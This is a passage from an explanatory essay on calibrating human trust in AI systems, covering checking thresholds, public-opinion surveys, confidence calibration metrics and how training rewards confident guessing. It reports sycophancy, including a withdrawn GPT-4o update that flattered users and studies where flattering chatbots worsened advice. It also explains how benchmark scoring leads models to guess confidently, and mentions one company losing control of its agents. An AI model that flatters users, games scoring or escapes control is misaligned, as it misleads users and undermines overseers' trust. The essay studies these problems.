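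Doctors have used this reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer set it out for diagnostic tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews its use for tuberculosis. When the disease is very unlikely, a doctor should neither test nor treat, because even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment. When it is very likely, she should treat without testing, because a negative result wouldn't change her mind. A test is useful only when the probability of disease falls between these two thresholds, which move closer together as the test becomes less accurate. The range is narrower still if the test is expensive or harmful.

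*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves a similar result for individual answers from a language model. When a quick but fallible check scores each answer, the best policy is to accept answers above one cut-off, reject those below a lower one, and use a stronger check on those in between. The woman with the headache could do this informally by accepting a chatbot's answer that agrees with the leaflet, rejecting one that contradicts it, and ringing the pharmacist if the leaflet is unclear.

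### What checking costs and who bears the loss

A company may be able to check only the doubtful part of a system's output if it has a way to identify that part. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance, such as extracting fees from fund documents and reconciling accounts. Each model did the work without special instructions, with an instruction to cite sources and state its confidence, and with a further step of reviewing its own output. Ahuja then calculated how much a person would have to check, starting with the items with the lowest confidence, to keep the remaining errors below 1% of all items.

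The plain version gave no sign of which items were doubtful, so the reviewer had to check all of them. With sources and stated confidence, the reviewer had to check 49%, and the remaining errors stayed below 1% on new cases in 17 of 20 combinations of model and task. Self-review reduced the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and kept errors below that limit in 16 of 20 combinations. The instruction to cite sources saved work because the reviewer knew better where to look, but it didn't make the models more accurate (94.8% of items were correct, compared with 96.2% for the plain version).

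One person carried out this small study, and most of the documents were artificial and tidier than real ones. A 1% limit would also be far too loose for the payment company, since it could leave an average loss of $100 per item when checking an item costs $20. When the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence separated right from wrong statements barely better than chance, so a reviewer who skipped the confident ones would have been skipping almost at random.

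The person who decides whether to check may not be the one who suffers from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI system unchecked, or delegate it and check the result. She weighs her effort against her own losses. If a wrong payment costs the clerk only the equivalent of $1,000 in blame and extra work, and checking costs her $20 of effort, she will check only when the failure rate is above 2%. The company wants her to check whenever it is above 0.2%, so she may check too little for the company even if she knows the failure rate exactly.

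Huang and colleagues' model also predicts abrupt changes in behaviour. The worker's gain from delegating is proportional to how much she delegates, so she does best to delegate everything or nothing. A slightly better AI system, or a slight difference in her ability to spot errors, can switch her from one to the other. An improvement in the system can therefore leave the employer worse off if the worker stops checking as a result. These results are derived mathematically and don't show how often workplaces fit the model. But the difference in incentives is common. A hospital, for example, decides how closely staff check an AI system's advice but doesn't bear the whole loss when that advice harms a patient, so the patient may be right to want more checking than the hospital provides.

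### Conditions that call for less trust

A situation justifies lower trust, even in a system with a good overall record, if it makes failures more likely, more harmful or harder to detect.

The loss depends partly on whether anyone notices an error in time to undo it. If the payment company's bank could reverse half of all wrong payments for $100 each, the average loss would fall from $10,000 to $5,050, and the company could tolerate about twice the failure rate. The same system therefore deserves less trust when its mistakes stay hidden or do permanent harm. Doctors also adjust to the stakes. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians chose what to do for hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For stable hospital patients, their choices implied a threshold for starting treatment of about an 80% probability of disease. For unstable patients, who could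 die while waiting, the threshold was 3.4%.

A good record also counts for less when the task lies outside what testers covered. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a medical model can do well on samples like those it learned from and badly on samples with rare features, even though the user asks for the same thing in both cases. If only 300 of the payment system's 3,000 clean trials involved foreign currencies, the cautious estimate for a foreign payment is back at 1%, and the check is worthwhile again. If none did, the company can rely only on its general knowledge of such systems.

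Recent updates have a similar effect because the old record may no longer apply. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that an update has raised the failure rate to 2%. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 2% × $10,000 = $20 to the expected loss, enough to pay for a check. Konrad and colleagues cite a real example, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. After an update, it is sensible to resume checking for a while, but users can do this only if they know the model has changed.

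Evidence that comes only from the seller deserves less trust, even if every published number is true. If a system fails 1% of the time, and the seller runs ten tests of 300 trials each and publishes the best one, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test will show no failures. A buyer who sees only that result can't apply the rule of three to it. A sales demonstration is even weaker evidence. In Ahuja's study, 57 of 72 combinations of model, task and set-up got everything right in a single run on a single case, but only 32 met a stricter standard that covered accuracy across all runs, consistency, genuine citations and informative confidence. Ahuja chose that standard himself, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact number.

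Users should also trust a system less when it may influence their judgement of its answers. Konrad and colleagues cite research by Sharma and others, who found that people's ratings can reward a model for agreeing with them. A user who judges such a model by whether its answers seem right is most likely to miss the errors that match her beliefs. The same problem arises if the company behind a chatbot earns money when users follow its advice. The user then needs a check that the system can't influence, such as an official leaflet or a person with no stake in the answer.

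### The cost of undertrust

Refusing a system that beats the alternative also causes harm. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 20 of every 100 tumours on a certain kind of scan, and would miss 15 with an AI system's help. A health service that refuses the system will miss another 500 of every 10,000 tumours. Nobody can identify those 500 patients, whereas a tumour that the AI system missed may become a news story. Konrad and colleagues argue more generally that a blanket ban does not account for the tasks on which AI does better than what people use now.

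Some evidence from medicine suggests that intuition can make people too cautious. De Rooij and colleagues compare two ways of setting the probability of tuberculosis at which a doctor should start treatment when no further test is available. When asked for this threshold, 28 health workers in Rwanda put it at 52.5%, while calculations based on the harms of the disease and the treatment put it between 2.7% and 11.9%. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, 242 health workers put it at 25%, compared with a calculated threshold of between 2.0% and 5.9%. If the calculations are right, many patients go without a treatment that would be more likely to help than to harm them.

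One explanation is that clinicians seem to consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. In the Rwandan study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. People deciding whether to adopt an AI system may likewise consider harm the system causes worse than harm it could have prevented. But this is only an analogy, and the intuitive thresholds may partly reflect real considerations that the calculations leave out, such as scarce resources.

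To avoid undertrust, people need to judge the alternative by the same standard as the AI system. The payment example assumed that the employee got 1 in 1,000 payments wrong, but a real company may never have measured her error rate. If the company compares the worst plausible rate for the system with a hopeful guess about the employee, it will tend to refuse systems that would have saved it money. Sometimes the alternative is very poor. If the pharmacy is shut and the woman with the headache has lost the leaflet, she may have to choose between the chatbot's answer and her own guess. Taking nothing until the morning may be safer than either, but waiting can also be dangerous if the problem is urgent.

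### Decisions with no known right answer

The expected-cost rule works only if people can say what counts as a wrong output and how much harm it would do. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions don't meet this condition. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the tool matched its accuracy, but that doesn't show that he decided well. He might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

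According to Benk and Sokol, research on calibrated trust makes three assumptions that may fail. It assumes that someone can judge whether the AI's output is correct, and that the standard for judging it is fixed, although advice can change what the user wants. It also assumes that the goals, options and possible consequences are already known, leaving only the choice of whether to follow the advice. Benk and Sokol call problems that fit these assumptions "small-world" problems and accept that calibration is useful for them. In "large-world" problems, people don't know all the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. A woman who asks a chatbot whether her elderly father should move into a care home has a problem of this kind.

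*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a more careful definition of appropriate reliance. Researchers often call reliance appropriate when people accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, but people don't know at the time which answers are right. Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. If she can't tell which 80, she should follow the AI every time. The common definition would count 20 of her decisions as overreliance, although she could not have expected to do better.

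Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance on an AI as the probability that she follows it when the two disagree. The appropriate level is the one that gives the highest expected payoff to an ideal decision-maker with the same information. They divide the person's shortfall from that payoff into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong questions. Suppose the two disagree on 100 questions, and the AI is right on 80 and the person on the other 20. If the information revealed which 80 the AI had right, an ideal decision-maker would follow it on those and get all 100 right. Someone who followed it on 80 questions chosen at random would have the same level of reliance but would get only 68 right on average.

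Guo and colleagues scored participants' answers to the law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment on explanations against a calculated ideal. They found that participants had relied on the AI somewhat too much, but that this lowered their scores only a little. Most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The ideal may be too demanding, because Guo and colleagues calculated it from the same data they used to score the participants, but a more conservative method supported the same conclusion. A general warning to trust AI less would help such users much less than a sign of which answers to doubt.

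Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, judge a decision by the information available when someone makes it. Taking an umbrella because rain is forecast is not a mistake, even if the day turns out dry. They reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which had tasks that researchers could score this way. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information to work out the best answer in at least one version of the experiment. Many published claims that people trust AI too much or too little are therefore weaker than they appear.

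These two papers answer part of the objection. A person doesn't need to know the right answer to rely on a system appropriately, as long as she can estimate the probabilities and the possible harms. The hiker's injury doesn't by itself show that he chose badly, and Benk and Sokol also want to judge decisions by more than their outcomes. But Benk and Sokol correctly reply that Guo and colleagues assume known goals and payoffs, so the framework works only once someone has settled what the decision is about. The framework also covers only the choice between the person's answer and the AI's, which leaves out the hiker's option of waiting for the fog to clear.

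Hullman and colleagues argue that anyone who rejects their standard for good decisions should defend another one as rigorously. Benk and Sokol's objection limits where the expected-cost rule applies, but they have not yet defended a replacement for it. They propose that AI tools should also help people choose a strategy and clarify their goals, but they offer no way to measure whether a tool does this well.

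Many large-world decisions contain smaller questions to which the rule applies. The woman with the elderly father can check a chatbot's figures for care-home fees and rely on it for such figures as far as its record justifies. But even a long record of correct figures would not show that it can judge how to weigh her father's independence against his safety. She can use it to find considerations she had missed, but she has no failure rate for that judgment to justify letting it decide.

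## What people's trust in AI responds to

Anyone who uses the expected-cost rule has to estimate how often a system is wrong. Few people have seen a test record, so most base their estimate on something else, such as their opinion of technology companies, how sure an answer sounds, or whether they have caught the system in a mistake. The resulting trust is warranted only if its basis changes when the system's trustworthiness changes.

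### What surveys ask

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG ran one of the largest surveys of trust in AI, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). Of those surveyed, 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 66% regularly chose to use them (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*).

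The survey treats trust as a willingness, for example, to rely on a system's output or to share information with it. These are different contracts, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, and a person may trust a system to keep one but not the other. In all 47 countries, people trusted the technical ability of AI systems more than their safety, security and effects on society, a difference that the single figure of 46% does not show.

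People appear less cautious in how they use AI at work than in their attitudes towards it. The University of Melbourne reports that 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These percentages describe employees, while the 46% describes everyone, so they are not directly comparable. But they suggest that a population can be wary of AI in general and still check too little of what it produces.

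Questions about particular tasks are more informative. Fakti.bg reports a poll that the research company Trend conducted in Bulgaria for a trade fair, AI EXPO BULGARIA 2026. Trend interviewed 1,002 adults face to face between 12 and 18 October 2026. Of these, 51% said they would fully or mostly trust an AI system with legal advice and assistance, but 56% would not trust one to diagnose an illness and prescribe treatment, 62% would not let one manage their savings, and 66% would not trust a driverless car.

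Those answers may depend more on control than on reliability. A person can ignore legal advice, but the other questions describe a system that makes the decision itself. People can sensibly be more cautious when a mistake would be harder to stop, even if they don't know how often the systems fail. The order of the answers doesn't simply follow the systems' records, since chatbots have invented court cases and some driverless fleets have reported fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The poll can't show whether Bulgarians would trust driverless cars more if the cars became ten times safer.

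The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* describes a better way to ask about trust in government use of AI. Its 2025 survey asked how likely public agencies were to meet each of six expectations when they use AI, including reducing costs and protecting personal information. Most people were sceptical. These questions at least specify what people are trusting agencies to do, so researchers could later compare the answers with what the agencies did.

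### Trust in systems, companies and regulators

In the United States, polls in the autumn of 2026 mostly asked about the companies and the pace of development:

- The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. Some 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.
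- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked adults how much trust they had in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% said a lot and 21% said some, while 29% said not so much and 45% said none.
- Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports on 8 October that 64% chose "too fast" in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

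None of these questions is about whether a system works. A person could think a chatbot gives excellent tax advice and also think its maker is reckless. Small changes between such polls also mean little. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

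People's trust in AI also depends on who is using it. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) asked Americans whom they trust to use AI responsibly, and subtracted the share who distrust each group from the share who trust it. The result was +16 for themselves, +7 for their family, −14 for AI companies and −18 for large technology companies. At least some of the +16 probably comes from people overrating themselves, since most people can't be more responsible than most other people.

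Trust in regulators varies much more between countries. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that an average of 54% of people across 30 countries trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted companies that use AI to protect their data. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81% of people in Singapore.

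Americans still want AI regulated despite their low trust in regulators. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (Veleonis, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered voters, in which 58% wanted more federal regulation of AI and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, so it has an interest in finding a crisis, but the two results are compatible. Many Americans want someone other than the developer to check these systems but don't know whom they would trust to do it.

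### Why a falling average cannot show better or worse calibration

The Melbourne team surveyed 17 of its countries both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By the later survey, more people there used AI, but people had become less trusting of it and more worried about it. This could mean that the public has learned about the systems' faults, or that it is turning away from useful technology.

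The average can't tell us which. Suppose system A is right 90% of the time and system B 30% of the time, and people at first expect each to be right 60% of the time. Two different changes could then lower average trust to 50:

| | Trust in A (right 90%) | Trust in B (right 30%) | Average trust | Average distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 points |
| After, if people learn which system is better | 80 | 20 | 50 | 10 points |
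| After, if people turn against the better system | 40 | 60 | 50 | 40 points |

The same fall to 50 can therefore occur when calibration improves greatly or when it worsens. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know, for the same task, how much people trust each system and how often it fails.

The systems also changed, which further complicates the comparison over time. In 2022 most people who answered a question about AI had never used a chatbot, and by early 2025 they might have had a particular one in mind. Answers to different questions also move in different directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people who think AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59%. People can expect more from a technology while trusting it less, as many do with cars and social media.

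### Whether institutional trust drives acceptance

Many people in the industry attribute public hostility to AI to a wider loss of faith in institutions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the hostility "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026). He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to exploit them. If he is right, people's trust in AI responds mostly to things that happened before current AI systems existed.

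Some polling supports him. Văn hóa's *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of American surveys, reports that 41% of Americans had little or no confidence in large technology companies in a Gallup summer poll, up from 32% a year earlier and 24% in 2020. In another poll, 69% did not trust companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon to act in their customers' interests, and the same share distrusted AI developers. Young Americans also distrust the industry's leaders fairly uniformly. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* reports a survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 in which between 65% and 81% distrusted each of nine prominent figures.

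The voter survey from Veleonis fits his account less well. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably by an average of 20 points, but viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably by 20 to 42 points. All eight are technology companies, so general suspicion of the industry can't explain the difference. The first four have sold people phones, software and deliveries for years, so their customers have some record to judge them by, although a good record in deliveries is not evidence about a language model.

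Surveys often find that people who trust institutions accept a technology more readily. The Melbourne team's 2023 report found that confidence in institutions and safeguards was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. But trust could lead to acceptance, acceptance could lead to trust, or something else could produce both. Researchers on genetically modified (GM) food have argued about this for more than 20 years. Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits on the Acceptance of Gene Technology*, proposed that trust in the institutions behind gene technology leads people to see more benefit and less risk in it, and therefore to accept it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, used British survey data to compare this account with the reverse, in which people first form an overall view of GM food and then trust or distrust its regulators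 accordingly. The reverse account fitted the data better. If it is right, a campaign to make people trust the regulator would do little for acceptance, because low trust in the regulator partly results from disliking the product.

Vaccines provide better evidence that trust can come first. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to attack vaccination in general. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) found that vaccination rates afterwards fell most in the districts with the most support for Islamist parties. Parents had a real reason to distrust the people running the campaigns, but their distrust spread to the vaccines, whose safety had not changed.

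The comparison with AI has limits. Early GM crops mainly benefited farmers, so shoppers gave up little by refusing them, while a chatbot benefits its user within seconds. That may be why two-thirds of people use AI even though fewer than half are willing to trust it. Users can also check some of a chatbot's answers, which they can't do with a vaccine. Trust in institutions therefore probably has less effect on whether people ask a chatbot to rewrite an email than on whether they accept AI in decisions they can't check or refuse, such as a hospital's choice of diagnostic software.

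People who use AI more also tend to have a better opinion of AI companies. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59% of people in Britain had an unfavourable view of the companies. Among daily users, 41% were favourable and 34% unfavourable, while 76% of people who had never used AI and 69% of those who had given it up were unfavourable. Experience may improve people's opinions, but people who dislike AI companies may also avoid their products. The poll did not follow the same people over time, so it can't separate these explanations.

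Distrust of a company can be warranted even when its current product works well, because a careless developer is more likely to release a bad update. News that a company cut its testing short, or lost control of its agents as OpenAI did in 2026, is therefore good evidence about future reliability. If people distrusted every company equally, whatever each one did, they would learn nothing from such news.

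### Fluent, long and flattering answers

People who ask a chatbot a question usually have to judge the answer by its words alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this by asking 301 people in the United States to read a language model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The answers came from two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and from a small version of GPT-4o on trivia questions.

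The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model gives to its chosen letter relative to the other letters, which ordinary users never see. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the standard explanations rated the right one higher only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The internal confidence was therefore useful for identifying which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of that information.

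People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers included many hard questions to get an even spread of confidence levels. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, compared with about 70% on all of MMLU by OpenAI's figures, and a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated by about 15 points. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

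In a second experiment, longer explanations increased people's trust but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some explanations ran to about 100 words, while others gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in about nine words. People ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the short ones, a difference too small to matter.

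It is understandable that people mistake fluency for accuracy. When a pharmacist explains a drug interaction clearly and at length, she probably understands it, because people find it hard to be fluent about something they don't know. A language model writes fluently about everything, so its fluency is almost no evidence that it is right. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reviews experiments in which people also tended to trust answers that contained references, even when the references were irrelevant or invented. Kim and colleagues' experiment on explanations suggests that opening a source helps users catch errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence for both effects, so adding citations can improve or worsen calibration depending on whether readers open them.

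Flattery also raises people's trust in AI, even though it makes the advice worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 1,604 people consider conflicts with others, some by discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

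Flattery doesn't always increase people's trust in a model. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), Carro gave participants factual questions and let them verify the answers. Those who used a model that agreed with whatever they suggested trusted it less than those who used the ordinary version. Someone who asks for the capital of a country can see that a model is pandering when it accepts a wrong guess. But people increasingly ask chatbots questions they can't check this way, such as whether they were right to shout at a sister.

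### Errors and repeated experience

Seeing a system make a mistake is one of the few ways an ordinary user gets direct evidence of its reliability. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, usually their own. One task was to predict business students' performance from their application records. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it make smaller errors than the person. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more readily than the model's.

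Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people changed their estimates more in response to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. This held for guesses about a stranger's weight and about how high songs would rank in the charts. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters took less notice of advice from either source, which made them less accurate.

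These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Many people seem to start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply once they see an error. Both the starting opinion and the revision can be wrong, so neither "people distrust algorithms" nor "people trust algorithms too much" is a good summary.

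Some loss of trust after an error is rational. Suppose the drug chatbot has answered 300 questions correctly. If we begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance that its next answer is wrong is 1 in 302, or about 0.33%. If that answer is wrong, the estimate for the one after it roughly doubles to 2 in 303, or about 0.66%. Switching to a source that fails 5% of the time would still be a mistake, of the kind Dietvorst and colleagues observed.

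People's trust also depends on how confident the system sounds. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had people bet on whether a simulated system's answers were right, after seeing its confidence in each. A few confident wrong answers reduced people's trust and their winnings, and trust recovered slowly. This reaction makes sense, because a confident error shows that the confidence score is unreliable.

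People miss many of the errors AI systems make in everyday use, so experience can raise their trust when it should lower it. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of a user's 100 questions wrong and she notices two of the errors. Judging from her experience, she would think it is right 98% of the time, but it is right only 90% of the time. More use will not correct her estimate unless she gets better at noticing errors. She is also most likely to notice errors on subjects she knows well, where she needs the chatbot least.

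In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a language model's answers raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. The 1,364 participants who completed the study answered questions and stated their confidence, then answered again after seeing the model's answer. Some also saw how confident the model was.

| What participants saw | Their accuracy, before and after | Their confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
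|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 63.0%, then 69.0% | 66.7%, then 77.7% | 3.7 points, then 8.7 |
| The model's answer and its confidence | 62.4%, then 69.9% | 68.5%, then 84.5% | 6.1 points, then 14.6 |

Both groups became more accurate with the model's help, but their confidence in their own answers rose about twice as much as their accuracy. Showing the model's confidence brought a slightly larger gain in accuracy and much more overconfidence. Over the ten rounds, participants who saw the model's confidence also became quicker to give their initial answers, before they saw the model's. They may have put less effort into their own judgement because they expected help, though practice with the format could also have made them faster.

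### Measuring a model's stated confidence

If users respond to how sure a model sounds, developers could better calibrate users' trust by making the model sound as sure as its accuracy warrants. They first have to measure how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. To find its confidence, they can read its internal probabilities or ask it how sure it is. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 means almost no chance that the answer is correct and 100 means total certainty.

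Researchers then group the answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. Steyvers and colleagues use the standard summary, the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group *m*, confₘ is their average confidence and accₘ is the share that were right. A score of zero means average confidence and accuracy match in every group.

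Suppose the drug chatbot answers 200 questions. It claims 90% confidence in 100 of them and gets 80 right, and it claims 60% confidence in the other 100 and gets 40 right. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so

ECE = (100/200 × 0.10) + (100/200 × 0.20) = 0.15

The model's stated confidence is 15 percentage points away from its accuracy on average, and in this case it is always too high. The formula counts only the size of each gap, so a model whose confidence was too low by the same amounts would also score 0.15.

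Confidence scores can have a low calibration error without being useful. The chatbot got 120 of the 200 questions right, or 60%. If it had claimed 60% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help its user decide which answers to check. The original scores were overconfident, but she could use them to find 60 of the 80 errors by checking only the 100 answers with the lower score. If every answer had the same score, she would have to pick 100 at random and would find about 40 errors. Developers therefore need to report both calibration and discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

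Current models still tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study (one whose analysis plan is published in advance), found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Models that reason before answering gave more finely graded confidence estimates. Overconfidence was greatest on hard tasks, while on the easiest tasks the models were underconfident. People show the same pattern, which is awkward for users because they most need a warning when a question is hard.

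*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* concludes that a model's stated confidence tracks how firmly it is committed to its answer more closely than whether the answer is correct. If a model is firmly committed to a common misconception, asking how sure it is will not reveal the error.

### Why training can reward confident guessing

Part of the problem is how developers score models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. As in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers, guessing never scores worse than leaving the question unanswered, however unsure the model is.

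OpenAI published an example with the paper, comparing two models on a test of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it made almost three times as many errors. A user who had to act on the answers would generally do better with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

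Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If the instructions ask for an answer only when the model is more than a fraction *t* sure, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 75%, the cost is 3 points. A model with a chance *p* of being right then expects

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is more than 75%, so the model does best by answering when it is sure enough and declining otherwise. By this scoring, o4-mini would have earned −201 points per 100 questions and the newer model −56. Both would have done better to decline every question, although neither knew about the penalty.

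Better scoring would not remove every error. Kalai and colleagues also argue that a model will make mistakes on arbitrary facts it has rarely seen, even if its training text contains no errors. If one in five birthdays in the text appears only once, they expect a model to get at least one in five birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, unless it declines to answer. No pattern links a person's name to a date of birth, so the model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned.

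Human ratings, like benchmarks, push models to sound sure. Developers train models on these ratings, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the raters in such data were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration error on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the later training that makes a model helpful and well behaved. The error was still fairly small, but the increase shows that a well-calibrated model can lose some of its calibration during this training.

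Developers can instead include confidence in the reward. A common choice is the Brier score, which penalises a model by (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is its stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when it states 70% confidence, and rises to 0.30 if it claims certainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) added this penalty to the usual reward for correct answers. The models' calibration improved considerably with no loss of accuracy, whereas training only for correct answers made calibration worse. The method needs questions with known answers, so it is easier to apply to mathematics than to advice about a quarrel.

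### What users do when a model states its doubts

People trust answers less when they are hedged. In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, people trusted answers that began "I am sure" most, "I am somewhat sure" less, and "I am not sure" least. The researchers varied these phrases independently of the model's real confidence. To see the effect of honest phrasing, they then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match that confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the model's accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the standard explanations.

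The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Participants had little specialist knowledge, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A participant who correctly doubted the model's answer still had three other options and no good way to choose between them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study, which similarly found that confidence scores calibrated people's trust without making their decisions more accurate. Even an accurate score of 70% doesn't show which 30 in every 100 answers with that score are wrong.

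Hedging can improve decisions in other settings. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When it expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A developer who rewords a system's hedges for style may therefore also change how much people rely on it.

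Simple, permanent disclaimers can also be effective, according to *PaperTrail* (2026), which reviews several such experiments, although they don't show users which answers to doubt. The review also reports that marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance, but often slowed users down and did not consistently improve their reliance on correct answers.

Uncertainty cues on individual words may backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared cues attached to single words, to the relationships an answer asserts, and to the answer as a whole. Cues on single words made people agree with the AI more often overall. Cues on relationships did not increase agreement, but people who saw them clicked fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI. They may have assumed the display meant that somebody had already checked the answer. If so,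 making a model's uncertainty more visible could make users less likely to find its mistakes.

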